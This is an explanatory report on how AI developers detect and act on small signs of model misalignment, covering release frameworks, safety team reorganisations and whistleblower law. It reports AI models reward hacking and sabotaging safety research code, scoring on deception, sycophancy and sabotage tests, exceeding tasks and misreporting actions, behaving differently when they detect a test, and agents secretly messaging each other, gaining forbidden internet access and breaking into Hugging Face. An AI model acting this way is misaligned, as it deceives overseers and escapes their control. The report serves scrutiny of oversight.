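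After the model learned to cheat, it also began misbehaving in ways that nobody had rewarded. When the researchers asked it to work on code for AI safety research, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time. Ordinary safety training then made it behave well in conversations, but it still misbehaved as an agent, so a product team that tested only conversations would have missed the problem.

When the researchers in the same study told the model during training that cheating was acceptable, it kept cheating almost all the time, but its other misaligned behaviour fell by 75–90%. This is a reason for caution about treating every instance of cheating as a warning, since the same small sign can accompany a serious problem in one model and very little in another, depending on how each was trained.

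None of this research measures how often a small sign in a released model leads to a large failure. The researchers mostly created one problem on purpose and then looked for another. A developer instead has to infer an unseen cause from a sign it has noticed. *Misalignment Patterns and RL Failure Modes in Frontier LLMs*, a survey of such behaviour, warns that deception is becoming harder to detect in advance as models become stronger.

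Suppose, using numbers invented for illustration, that 5% of new models have a serious hidden problem, that 90% of those models show some small sign of it, and that 30% of sound models show the same sign for harmless reasons. A model that shows the sign then has about a 14% chance of having the problem. This is nearly three times the original risk, so somebody should investigate. But about six in seven of the models that show the sign would be sound, so a company that cancelled every such release would mostly be cancelling good models.

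A sensible company would therefore give someone the duty to investigate small signs, and the power to hold a release until they have finished.

### When does OpenAI's framework require action?

OpenAI's 2025 framework recognises that a model could cause severe harm on its own as well as by helping a malicious user. But it requires safeguards against misalignment only once a model is capable enough in one of the tracked categories.

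| Capability a model has reached | Safeguards against misalignment |
|---|---|
| High, biological and chemical | None specified; OpenAI must protect against misuse and theft |
| High, cybersecurity | Required before large-scale use inside OpenAI |
| High, AI self-improvement | None specified; OpenAI must protect against theft |
| High in any category, plus the ability to act alone for long periods | A report on the safeguards, listed as a "potential response" |
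| Critical in any category | Required during development, though OpenAI had not yet specified the standard |

Under these rules, a model that lied constantly but was poor at hacking might not require any safeguards against misalignment. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* concludes that cybersecurity is the only clear trigger for these safeguards, and criticizes the omission of High self-improvement. The criticism is reasonable, since a model that does much of OpenAI's research would have many opportunities to affect how the company trains and tests later models.

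Looking at capability first is reasonable because a misaligned model that can't do much is unlikely to cause a catastrophe, and OpenAI would waste effort by building elaborate defences against it. But weak models are also the safest ones in which to study misalignment. If a company doesn't require anyone to explain a model's misbehaviour until the model is dangerous, it loses some of the warning it could have got from earlier models.

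The restriction matters less for OpenAI's leading models than it did in 2025. The company already applied safeguards for High cyber capability to GPT-5.4 Thinking, and it rated Astra as Critical. Smaller models, and updates that change a model's manner without making it more capable, can still fall outside the rules.

Even when the rules apply, they give OpenAI a lot of latitude. It can argue that a model isn't capable of acting alone, that it has good values, that it follows instructions, that people and other AI systems are supervising it well, or that it lacks the access to do harm, and it doesn't have to establish all five. One objection in the commentary is that good behaviour in tests is weak evidence about a model's values, because a model might misbehave only rarely.

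The arithmetic supports this objection. If a model did something dangerous in one of every 100,000 tasks, a test of 10,000 tasks would have less than a 10% chance of revealing it. If people then gave the model ten million tasks a day, it would do something dangerous about 100 times a day. Monitoring during use is therefore a more convincing safeguard against rare misbehaviour than a clean test result, as long as someone acts on the findings.

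OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* addresses the subject more directly by listing loss of control as a separate risk. It also covers the risk that some models OpenAI uses only internally will get around the company's oversight.

Both frameworks, however, cover misalignment because it could cause a catastrophe. If a model exaggerates how much work it has done, and there is no apparent way this could lead to a catastrophe, the finding goes to whoever is responsible for the model's ordinary behaviour.

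### How xAI tests large and small problems together

xAI doesn't separate the two so sharply. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), published on 7 April, has a section on loss of control that covers tendencies that could cause catastrophic harm, such as deception and sabotage, and tendencies that could cause lesser harm, such as sycophancy and overconfidence. During training, xAI uses another model to judge how serious a bad behaviour is and lowers the reward accordingly.

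| Tendency | What xAI measured | Grok 4 | Grok 4.20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deception | Lying under pressure | 43% | 27% |
| Sycophancy | Changing an answer after a misleading hint | 7% | 4% |
| Sycophancy | Giving substantially different answers to users with opposite beliefs | 36% | 35% |
| Sycophancy | Validating a user's delusions | 4% | 2% |
| Sabotage | Acting against the user in a test scenario | 23% | 14% |
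| Sabotage | Acting against xAI in a test scenario | 12% | 4% |

Sycophancy is difficult to assign to one team. The single-agent version of Grok 4.20 rarely gave in to a false hint about chemistry, but in about a third of paired conversations its answer depended on what the user already believed. The first result might satisfy someone responsible for factual accuracy, but the second would worry someone responsible for preventing political bias or delusion.

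In some of the sabotage scenarios, the tester gave Grok evidence that its operator was doing something appalling, such as deliberately flooding a village. Grok sometimes intervened, as many people would want it to. A developer has to decide how a model should behave in such cases before judging whether 14% is too high, and that decision belongs in a model spec.

Grok 4.20 did clearly worse than Grok 4 on one measure. It went along with system prompts that encouraged misuse 32% of the time, compared with 16% for Grok 4. xAI attributed this to the model's improved ability to follow system prompts. The finding was important because of what had happened when xAI's own prompts went wrong in 2025, but xAI judged that the model didn't pose significantly more risk than earlier ones and released it.

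Testing these tendencies together makes it easier to notice when reducing one has increased another. But the card doesn't identify who receives the results or which score would stop a release. The framework then in force set a limit only for dishonesty, and xAI removed that limit two months later. An employee who objected to the 32% figure could have cited the published number but had no rule to cite.

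### Where findings go at Anthropic and Google

Anthropic's system cards include much longer assessments of alignment, which cover sycophancy, deception and attempts to undermine oversight. Its May 2025 card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 disclosed that Apollo Research, an outside testing organisation, had advised against releasing an early version of Opus 4 because it deceived people so often. Apollo could only give advice, but its finding led Anthropic to retrain the model. Anthropic released the model once it concluded that the problem was largely fixed.

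Anthropic also reports problems that arise during training. According to Mowshowitz, one of its risk reports describes how the company had to rewind the training of its Mythos model after a serious alignment mistake. This expensive correction suggests that Anthropic's alignment staff can interrupt work well before a launch.

For the most serious risks, Anthropic's 2025 policy required the company to argue that it had identified the dangers from models pursuing misaligned goals and reduced them to an acceptable level. As at OpenAI, this requirement applied only once models reached a certain level of capability. *All the lab's AI safety plans (2025)*, a comparison of developers' policies, notes that high-risk cases went to Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that chooses some of the directors. Milder findings appear in the system card, with no published score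 at which they would block a release.

Google's framework has a separate misalignment category, but that category focuses on ability. For its safety report on Gemini 3 Pro, Google tested whether the model had the reasoning skills it would need to undermine human control, and concluded that it had not reached the level of concern. This is useful evidence about the model's potential to cause a catastrophe, but it doesn't show whether the model tends to deceive people in small ways, since a model that lied often but clumsily might pass.

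If a Google model reaches an alert threshold, one or more of the company's safety and compliance councils must approve a response plan. Such a finding therefore goes to a designated body, although Google's policy names several possible councils.

| Developer | Who receives a serious finding | Can it stop a release? | What happens to a milder one |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Safety Advisory Group, then the company's leaders | Yes, under the framework if the model has reached a relevant threshold | Launch decision-makers consider it; deception can block |
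| Anthropic | Senior leaders, with high-risk cases going to the board and the trust | Yes, if the risk is not acceptable | Goes into the system card and may lead to retraining |
| Google | Safety and compliance councils | Yes, if the model has reached a framework level and its safeguards are inadequate | No published rule |
| xAI | Not stated in the Grok 4.20 card | Dishonesty only, until June 2026, with exceptions | Goes into the system card |

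### Why did OpenAI shelve GPT-6.1 Astra?

OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra because it showed deception and a willingness to go beyond its task, although it had not hurt any customers. The cancellation is good evidence that an alignment result can stop a major release.

OpenAI's decision to scrap Astra 6.1 was expensive. In *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, Jackson (2026) notes that the news came a day before OpenAI's annual developer event and that some users promised to switch to Anthropic. Jackson also considers whether OpenAI was seeking publicity by making its technology sound powerful, but observes that investors had been reacting badly to safety concerns.

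It is less clear that the *Preparedness Framework* was the reason for the decision, although the framework could have supported it. OpenAI had already rated GPT-6 Astra as Critical for cybersecurity, and GPT-6.1 was presumably at least as capable, so the company needed safeguards against misalignment. To argue that GPT-6.1 was safe, OpenAI could have said, among other things, that the model showed minimal signs of deception and reliably followed instructions. The two poor test results that Kanchwala reported, on staying within the task and reporting actions, would have weakened both arguments.

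But Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, reportedly explained the decision by citing alignment tests and a comparison with the previous model, not a framework threshold. In the words Ray quotes, the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, which could mean any internal standard. Jackson doesn't mention the framework and describes the decision as seemingly unilateral. OpenAI had also promised after the GPT-4o episode to let deception block a launch, and that promise applies whether or not a model is dangerous enough for the framework.

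OpenAI most likely applied a general standard for releases, which it took more seriously because its models had become so capable. If so, safety staff stopped a model without first showing that it could kill thousands of people. Jain's comment that development must be safe "no matter whether that's in the company" or after release suggests that the concern went beyond customers.

The standard is still vague. Comparing a model with its predecessor is a practical way to notice a decline, but it works as a standard only if the predecessor was acceptable. On the day OpenAI confirmed the cancellation, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that GPT-6 Astra, already on the market, carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. The model often seemed to detect that it was in a simulation, so it might behave differently in reality. Robert Kirk, who leads the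 institute's alignment testing, still found the results concerning, partly because the model also attacked targets it had described as real.

Jackson credits OpenAI for the decision but argues that no private company should be making it, because a competitor facing the same results might release the model. OpenAI planned to keep using the same underlying model for later versions of GPT-6 while it worked on the problems. Outsiders would have to rely on the company to judge whether it had fixed them.

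### What happens when someone notices a problem?

OpenAI can also stop the internal use of a model. Its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model the company built to work alone for very long periods. During limited use by employees, the model behaved in unwanted ways that existing tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests based on the failures, improved its monitoring and then restored limited access.

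The pause was a reasonable response to small signs, and an OpenAI employee who posts as roon pointed out that it had somewhat hindered the company's own work. In *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, Mowshowitz welcomed the pause but warned that this method works only if the developer looks for the underlying cause. A company that keeps trying to "patch the marginal issue over and over" may end up with a model that passes every new test but still has the original problem.

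OpenAI published that account on 20 July, the day it worked out that its own agents had broken into Hugging Face. Before the break-in, employees had noticed small signs, but the company had not acted on them. *OpenAI Offers Straight Laced Postmortem*, a critical commentary, quotes OpenAI's admission that an internal team had seen agents exchanging messages and gaining forbidden internet access as early as late May. In late June, on-call staff investigated another alert and advised that the test could continue. The leaders responsible for responding to incidents learned how significant the messages were only after the break-in.

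OpenAI wrote in its summary that some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response", but in the full report only that they "could have". "Should" implies that somebody had a duty to act. The framework did cover cybersecurity, so this failure had little to do with a missing category. The staff who saw the signs evidently had some responsibility for monitoring, but they lacked a clear rule on when they had to escalate unexpected behaviour during a test.

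OpenAI has since tried to make that responsibility clearer. On 16 September 2026, it published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, which covers how the company tracks, investigates and discloses misalignment. At the same time, it released six reports on unexpected or concerning behaviour from the previous six months. Wheatley (2026), in *OpenAI unveils new framework for reporting 'AI misalignment'*, called them "six more worrying incidents".

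This is a voluntary reporting framework rather than a safety framework in the usual sense, and it covers what OpenAI does after noticing a problem. Its advantage is that OpenAI can now report behaviour that hasn't caused severe harm, including small signs of misalignment that meet none of the five criteria for a tracked category. Publishing the reports also lets other developers look for the same behaviour in their own models.

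Twelve days later, OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any reinforcement learning on their most advanced models. Its guidelines for these documents include investigating misalignment incidents. Under this approach, an unexplained incident could delay training, months before anyone considers a launch.

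The large training run that OpenAI put on hold in August was an early example. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* quotes the company as wanting "more evidence of alignment" before going ahead. But the September guidelines are not yet binding. OpenAI describes a full safety case as an aspiration, partly because each new level of capability makes a model's behaviour harder to predict. It was also still working on a framework to codify the practices.

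By 18 November, when it published *Managing frontier AI risk*, OpenAI was presenting alignment tests, followed by close monitoring, as a normal part of internal deployment. It also listed incident response and disclosure among the ways it manages risk. The company said its stricter requirements were slowing its releases, as one would expect if the tests had real consequences.

OpenAI still chooses which incidents to investigate and what to publish about them. Governments provide only partial oversight. According to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, state officials said that even the Hugging Face break-in did not meet California's threshold for mandatory reporting. OpenAI did notify the European authorities, but EU rules don't require an independent investigation. Less serious problems, such as a model exaggerating its work or flattering its users, would almost certainly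 fall below a legal threshold too.

After Anthropic disclosed the visa applications, the White House's new task force on AI said that developers must report incidents involving their models immediately. It put Emil Michael, a senior defence official, in charge of designing the process. Someone outside the developers could then receive reports of small signs of misalignment for the first time, but only if Michael's definition of an incident includes misbehaviour that has done little harm. A broad definition could produce more trivial reports than officials can handle, so they would need a way to pick out the few that point to a deeper problem.

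## Have safety teams' responsibilities actually narrowed?

Since 2024, OpenAI has dissolved three teams that worked on the long-term effects of AI, and in August 2026 the Financial Times reported that it had dissolved a fourth. Most of the work moved to other teams, and OpenAI did more on emotional dependence and mental health over the same period, so the evidence that its safety staff now work on fewer problems is weaker than it looks.

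A company can shorten a team's list of problems, dissolve the team, or move its work elsewhere, and reports often treat these as the same event. OpenAI dropped persuasion from its safety framework in April 2025 without closing a team. When it dissolved a team in February 2026, it moved every member to another one. The important question for someone worried about a particular harm is whether anybody still has the job of working on it, with enough time, computing power and authority to do it well.

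### What happened to OpenAI's teams?

In 2023, OpenAI gave up looking for a new head of trust and safety and replaced the division with three teams, according to *OpenAI split its trust and safety team* (2023). Safety Systems would work on releasing models safely, Superalignment on controlling AI that surpasses humans, and Preparedness on assessing the dangers of new models. OpenAI has reorganised these and related teams many times since.

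| Date | What changed | Where the work went |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | OpenAI dissolved Superalignment | Wider research teams |
| October 2024 | It dissolved AGI Readiness | Several other teams |
| April 2025 | The head of Preparedness moved to another job | Several teams, though OpenAI later appointed a new head |
| September 2025 | Model Behavior joined a larger training group | The same people, under a new manager |
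| End of 2025 | The head of model policy, which covers mental health, was due to leave | The same team, reporting to the head of safety systems |
| February 2026 | OpenAI dissolved Mission Alignment | Several other teams |
| July 2026 | Safety teams began reporting to a research executive | The same teams |
| August 2026 | The Financial Times reported the end of Preparedness, which OpenAI denied | Separate leaders for each risk |

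Superalignment probably lost the most, and much of that loss came before it closed. OpenAI had promised the team a fifth of its computing power, but the team received about 1–2%, on the oldest hardware, according to a New Yorker investigation that Tech Brew summarises. Its mandate was therefore far larger than its resources. OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024 and moved the remaining members into broader research, as Fortune (2024) reported.

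The only available headcount comes from Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in April 2024. In August, Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024) that only about 16 of the roughly 30 people who had worked on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI) were left. This is one former employee's estimate. It partly covers months after Kokotajlo left, and it doesn't include later hiring.

Work on long-term alignment certainly continued. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter from October 2026, Korbak, Wang and Balesni write that before OpenAI dismissed them, they tested models for misalignment, helped run a programme on safety cases and studied whether people can monitor a model's written reasoning. The letter criticises OpenAI's conduct, so they had little reason to exaggerate how much safety work the company did.

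OpenAI's AGI Readiness team offers a better example of a problem that may no longer be anyone's responsibility. Miles Brundage led the team, which advised on how prepared OpenAI and the rest of the world were for AGI. When Brundage left in October 2024, OpenAI distributed the staff among other teams, according to Fortune (2024). The economists had an obvious place under the company's chief economist. It is much less clear who took over judging whether OpenAI itself was ready, which Brundage thought it wasn't.

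Mission Alignment might have been a candidate, since OpenAI had created it a month earlier to promote the company's mission of making AGI benefit everyone. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reports that OpenAI moved the team's seven employees to other teams in early 2026 and made its leader, Joshua Achiam, "chief futurist". By mid-August, Achiam had left too. Work can therefore survive one reorganisation but disappear a few months later when the person who inherited it leaves.

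OpenAI's Model Behavior team was among those closest to everyday harm, and its members had sensed that the flattering GPT-4o update was "off". The team had about 14 people when OpenAI merged it into the group that trains models after their initial training. Its founding leader, Joanne Jang, left the team to start another research project within the company. The merger put the people who understood sycophancy closer to the training that causes it, but it may also have made it harder for them to object as a team.

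OpenAI's model policy team was responsible for how ChatGPT responds to users in crisis. WIRED's *A Research Leader Behind ChatGPT’s Mental Health Work Is Leaving OpenAI* reported that the team's head, Andrea Vallone, was due to leave at the end of 2025 and that OpenAI was looking for a replacement. Vallone then joined Anthropic, according to Dataconomy. Losing the leader of this work as the lawsuits were multiplying was a setback, but the list of problems OpenAI worked on still grew. The company added longer mental-health tests and published an open benchmark.

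### Does it matter that safety reports to research?

In July 2026, OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, told staff that the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, whose job expanded to vice president of research and safety. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, was leaving, and Saachi Jain became interim head. This was the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had put its safety organisation under a research leader, according to *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026).

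In a memo that WIRED saw, Chen argued that "the demands on safety continue to increase" because OpenAI was training models faster and releasing them more often. If safety staff join a project early, they can change how a model learns instead of objecting to the finished product. Joining early makes sense for problems like sycophancy that begin in training.

The drawback is that the same executive is now responsible for both research progress and the safety work that might slow it down. A safety team with direct access to the chief executive can at least raise a disagreement there, whereas a research leader may settle it before the chief executive hears of it. OpenAI later shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which shows that it can still stop a launch under the new arrangement, at least over deception.

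Faster releases also reduce what a safety team can do, even if its mandate stays the same. OpenAI gave staff just nine days to test GPT-4o before its original launch in 2024, according to Fortune's sources. On a schedule that short, a long test of emotional dependence is an obvious candidate to cut, particularly if no published rule requires it.

### The dispute over the preparedness team

The Financial Times reported in mid-August 2026 that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July. The team had assessed whether models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. According to the newspaper, OpenAI had given responsibility for areas such as biology and cybersecurity to senior staff in existing teams, and described the change as part of "streamlining" before going public. The report was especially damaging because OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face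 only weeks earlier.

An OpenAI spokesperson told several outlets, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." The company said its research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to Jain, whom it now called its head of safety. In *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026), Engadget apologised for its original story and said it understood that the only change was that Dylan Scandinaro was no longer head of preparedness.

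The Financial Times did not withdraw its report. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, added OpenAI's denial but pointed out that the division of work by subject was not in dispute. Nobody appeared to have lost a job. Both sides therefore seem to agree that separate people lead the work on each risk and that all the work continues, but they disagree about whether those people still form a team.

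OpenAI had organised the work in much the same way before. When Joaquin Quiñonero Candela stepped down as head of preparedness in 2025, a spokesperson said several teams were already sharing the work. OpenAI kept testing models under its framework for the next year, and on 1 September 2026 it rated Astra as Critical for cybersecurity, so dividing up the work didn't stop the testing in either period.

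Constantin objects that "no single team now holds the whole picture". This could matter when a danger spans more than one risk area. The Hugging Face break-in was both a cybersecurity failure and a case of models doing what nobody had asked. A head of preparedness could have made such a case a priority across the whole team, whereas a leader for one risk might reasonably assume a colleague was dealing with it. Jain can still bring the leaders together, and the Safety Advisory Group reviews all the tracked categories, but Jain has many other responsibilities.

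CTech's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks* reports that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, defended the restructuring as a "deeper integration between research, safety and security and model development". One of the Financial Times' sources described "a bubbling sense of anxiety" among staff that the company wasn't focused enough. Both statements can be true, because a sensible reorganisation can still unsettle people, especially when several of their leaders leave in the same summer.

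The three areas OpenAI named are the three tracked categories in its *Preparedness Framework*. This suggests that the framework determines how OpenAI organises its work on catastrophic risk as well as which tests it publishes. A problem that becomes a tracked category is likely to get a senior person whose job is to understand it. The same team was expected to spend time on persuasion until OpenAI removed it from the tracked categories.

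The match doesn't show that nobody is responsible for other harms. Journalists had asked about Preparedness, so OpenAI had no reason to list the people working on mental health or child safety. It also didn't name a leader for harmful manipulation, although its *Frontier Governance Framework* covers that risk and someone presumably has to assess it.

The dispute over the preparedness team matters little for most harms outside the framework. Emotional dependence, for example, was never that team's responsibility. A bigger danger is that urgent cybersecurity work will take up the attention of executives who are also responsible for ordinary users.

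### Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta

Anthropic has a Societal Impacts team that studies how people use its models and how that use affects them. In December 2025, The Verge reported that the team had nine members in a company of more than 2,000 people. In March 2026, Anthropic combined the team with its economists and the team that tests models for extreme risks to form the Anthropic Institute, which it planned to expand. This gave research on societal effects a more prominent place in the company, though the researchers study harms and don't approve releases.

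A separate Safeguards group at Anthropic writes usage policies, builds protections and works on how Claude responds to people in distress. Mrinank Sharma, who led its research team and had previously studied sycophancy, resigned in February 2026. Vallone joined Anthropic from OpenAI around the same time, strengthening its expertise in mental health. A list of people leaving AI companies over safety would include both, even though Vallone moved to safety work at another developer.

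Google DeepMind's AGI safety and alignment researchers wrote in August 2024 that their team had grown by 39% in 2023 and by another 37% so far in 2024, so it had nearly doubled in about 20 months. But these researchers mostly study misalignment and dangerous capabilities, which Google's framework already covers.

There is no similar figure for user wellbeing at Google, but its large studies of manipulation must have required a substantial group of people. However, in early 2024 Google split up its Responsible Innovation team, which had reviewed products against the company's ethical principles before launch. It moved much of the team into trust and safety, where staff do much of their work after launch.

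Meta broke up its Responsible AI team in November 2023 and moved most of its members to the group building generative AI products. The company said this would bring responsible development closer to the products. A few months later, according to the messages in the New Mexico case, that group's leaders refused requests for parental controls on chatbots. Moving safety specialists into a product group doesn't guarantee that its leaders will take their advice.

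Mark Zuckerberg told the US Senate in January 2024 that about 40,000 people worked on safety and security at Meta. This figure covers moderation and security across all of Meta's platforms, so it is almost no help in estimating how many people protect children from its chatbots.

The most worrying change at Meta is the automation of its product reviews. In May 2025, NPR reported from internal documents that the company planned to automate up to 90% of its risk assessments, potentially including some on risks to young people. Meta said that people would still handle novel and complex issues. That October, it cut jobs in its risk organisation because automation had reduced the need for them. Having fewer reviewers could weaken protection against the harms that Meta's safety framework leaves to these reviews. Automated reviews might be more consistent, but they can easily miss harms that the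 review form doesn't cover.

### A government body that narrowed its remit openly

In February 2025, the UK government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, said it would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The institute had previously included bias among the societal effects it studied, so the change narrowed its mandate.

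The government also created a criminal misuse team with the Home Office to study fraud and the use of AI to make child sexual abuse images. These harms are covered even if they don't kill thousands of people, so in this respect the new remit is broader than a typical developer's framework.

The institute also kept studying some subtler harms, although its new name might suggest that it had stopped. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published that December, covers emotional use of chatbots and includes a survey in which about a third of UK adults said they had used AI for emotional support or social interaction in the past year. The institute also worked on the 2026 study in which AI out-persuaded debate champions.

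Still, it was useful that a minister publicly announced what the institute would no longer focus on, because researchers who cared about bias then knew to look elsewhere for funding or partners. When a company reorganises, outsiders often learn about it from a leaked memo and rarely learn which problems, if any, the company has dropped.

### How reliable is the evidence?

News reports overstate conflict because people who leave in protest have a reason to talk and a quiet hire rarely makes the news. Future Humanism (2026), for example, described a "quiet, steady procession" of safety researchers leaving AI companies that February. Even an accurate list of departures doesn't show whether a team is shrinking. A department of 100 people that loses 15 a year and replaces them all stays the same size.

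Executives outside safety also left OpenAI in the summer of 2026. Its chief revenue officer and a former chief operating officer left in the same week as its head of ethics, according to Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026). One source called the wider changes an overdue removal of underperforming leaders. That description may be unfair to individuals, but it is harder to attribute all the departures to a retreat from safety when they included such a range of executives.

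Repetition can also make a claim look better supported than it is. Engadget, CTech and Constantin all based their stories about Preparedness on the same Financial Times report. OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026), a machine-written entry in a database of AI incidents, recorded the disbanding as fact. Someone counting sources would find at least four, but only the Financial Times did original reporting.

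Company statements have the opposite bias. Executives nearly always describe a reorganisation as integration or focus, whether it strengthens the work or weakens it. OpenAI's denial was useful because it named the three areas and the person in charge, but it didn't include the number of people working on each risk before and after the change.

Developers rarely publish staffing by risk area, and spending figures are almost as scarce. In August 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its new monitoring of models in development would add roughly 20% to the computing power used by the work it monitors, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). An expense that large suggests that safety work as a whole was growing. But the monitoring is for catching models that misbehave or break into other systems, so it wouldn't help a user who had become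 dependent on ChatGPT.

Research output is a rough measure of priorities. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss et al., 2025) examined 1,178 papers on safety and reliability that five large AI companies and six universities published between January 2020 and March 2025. It found that the companies increasingly concentrated on alignment and on testing models before release, and gave less attention to problems that arise in use, such as bias. It also found large gaps in research on persuasive and addictive features.

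This is the best evidence that priorities have narrowed, because it doesn't depend on what disgruntled employees or press offices say. But companies don't publish all their work, and a trust and safety team that protects millions of people may never write a paper. The data also end in March 2025, so they exclude the work that followed the GPT-4o episode and most of the chatbot lawsuits.

The evidence fits a shift in research towards catastrophic risks up to early 2025, followed by growth in work on some everyday harms after they became scandals. It doesn't support the stronger claim that developers have steadily taken responsibility for such harms away from their safety teams. In several of the best-documented cases, including emotional dependence at OpenAI, the harm was not firmly part of the release process to begin with.

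## What can an employee do about a harm the framework leaves out?

Suppose an engineer in California works for an AI developer that is about to launch a companion feature for its chatbot. The chatbot remembers a user's worries, asks about them the next day and sends a message if the user has been quiet. During a small trial, the engineer notices that some teenagers talk to it past midnight and mention giving up on their friends. The engineer believes the feature will hurt teenagers, but has no part in approving it.

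The engineer can object inside the company, go to a regulator or talk to a journalist. None of these routes clearly requires the company to respond before the launch.

### Reporting a violation of the framework

OpenAI promises to correct any violation of its *Preparedness Framework* if an employee reports it and an investigation confirms it, but launching the companion feature would not violate the framework.

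The engineer could argue that the framework should apply to the launch. OpenAI lists "significant new features" among the changes that can bring an existing model back under the framework, and the Safety Advisory Group decides unclear cases. But the change must also be one that could plausibly take the model over a capability threshold. Remembering a user's worries doesn't make a chatbot better at designing weapons, so the group could reasonably turn the engineer down.

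Asking for a summary of the test results wouldn't help the engineer much either. The summary would cover only how the model did on biology, hacking and AI research, and which safeguards the advisory group recommended for those risks.

Meta wrote in its 2026 framework that it was still developing a reporting protocol. Employees will be able to report noncompliance with the framework, or a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety arising from catastrophic risk. The engineer's concern fits neither category. The terms are otherwise good, as Meta promises regular updates, protection from retaliation, and anonymity for those who want it. All reports will go to the Chief AI Officer, the Director of Alignment and Risk, and an internal governance team. The officer and the director decide whether to release a model, so an employee who objected to a release would partly be appealing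 to the people who had approved it.

### Other routes inside the company

Both companies also have general complaint policies, OpenAI's Raising Concerns Policy and Meta's whistleblower and complaint policy. These work best for misconduct like fraud or harassment, where an investigator can establish whether somebody broke a rule. The engineer is complaining about a bad product decision that the rules allow, so an investigator could correctly find no violation and close the case.

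Product review is more promising because it happens before launch and reviewers can consider any kind of harm. At Meta, the review must also include a check that promised safeguards are in place. The engineer would do better to bring reviewers a measurement than an impression, since OpenAI's testers had only impressions when they lost the argument over GPT-4o. For example, the engineer could simulate 500 conversations between the chatbot and lonely 14-year-olds and count how often it encourages them to see their friends.

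Company lawyers have most reason to intervene if the feature breaks a specific law. California's companion chatbot law, SB 243, which took effect in January 2026, requires operators to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. If an operator knows a user is a minor, it must also remind them at least every three hours that they are talking to an AI and should take a break. The lawyers would probably insist on these reminders, but a teenager who sees them can still become dependent on the chatbot, and the law doesn't forbid that.

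Taking the harm to the board is harder, because neither OpenAI's framework nor Meta's gives an employee the right to put a matter before the directors. OpenAI's board has a Safety and Security Committee that oversees decisions made under its framework. Meta's board has a wider scope, overseeing the company's compliance on products and regulation, which could include a companion feature.

### Which disclosures does SB 53 protect?

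SB 53, the California law that requires large developers to publish a framework, also protects some whistleblowers. Under the text that FindLaw reproduces, a developer may not retaliate against a "covered employee" who has reasonable cause to believe one of two things:

- the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety resulting from a catastrophic risk;
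- the developer has violated the law's rules on transparency.

The employee can report the problem to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague who has authority to investigate it. The developer can't use a contract to prevent these disclosures.

SB 53 protects all employees who report a violation of the act, but it protects only "covered employees" who report a catastrophic risk that breaks no law, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*. Covered employees are people whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* finds the boundaries of this group ambiguous. Legislators removed contractors from the protections while amending the bill, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly.

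A large developer must also give covered employees an anonymous way to report internally. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig (2025), it must update the employee who made the report every month on its investigation, and share the reports and its responses with officers and directors every quarter. Tech Policy Press adds that an officer or director whom the employee accuses of wrongdoing doesn't receive this quarterly update. Meta's planned protocol would benefit from a similar precaution.

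These provisions barely help the engineer. Someone who builds a companion feature probably isn't a covered employee, and dependence among teenagers doesn't meet the law's definition of catastrophic risk. Even a biosecurity specialist with a valid report might not get an answer in time. OpenAI once gave its staff nine days to test a model, so a company could launch a model well before the first monthly update is due.

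### What do other laws add?

An older California law, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, is more useful to the engineer. It protects any employee who reports a suspected violation of a state or federal law or regulation, whatever the subject. The engineer needs only reasonable cause to believe there was a violation, not proof.

| | SB 53 | California Labor Code, section 1102.5 | Proposed federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act |
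|---|---|---|---|
| Who has protection | Staff who handle the most serious safety risks; all employees for violations of SB 53 | Any employee | Employees and contractors |
| What they can report | Danger from catastrophic risk; violations of SB 53 | Violations of any state or federal law or regulation | Violations of federal law involving AI; failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger |
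| Whom they can tell | Attorney general, federal authorities, or people at the company who can act | Government agencies, or people at the company who can act | Regulators, Congress, or people at the company who can act |
| Does it cover the companion feature? | Almost certainly not | Only if the engineer reasonably suspects that it breaks a law | Possibly |

The engineer's best argument under section 1102.5 may be about advertising. Suppose the company tells parents that the chatbot encourages teenagers to spend time with friends, but its own trial suggests the opposite. The engineer could reasonably suspect that the company is deceiving customers, which consumer protection law forbids. The state attorneys general who sued OpenAI in October 2026 rely on a similar theory.

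The engineer's protection therefore depends less on how badly the feature hurts teenagers than on what the company has told the public about it. If a company has made no promises to parents, its employees have less to report.

The United States has no general federal law protecting whistleblowers in private companies. Securities law protects employees who report that a company has misled its investors, which can include misleading them about harm to children. It wouldn't protect an employee who reported a harm that the company had described honestly.

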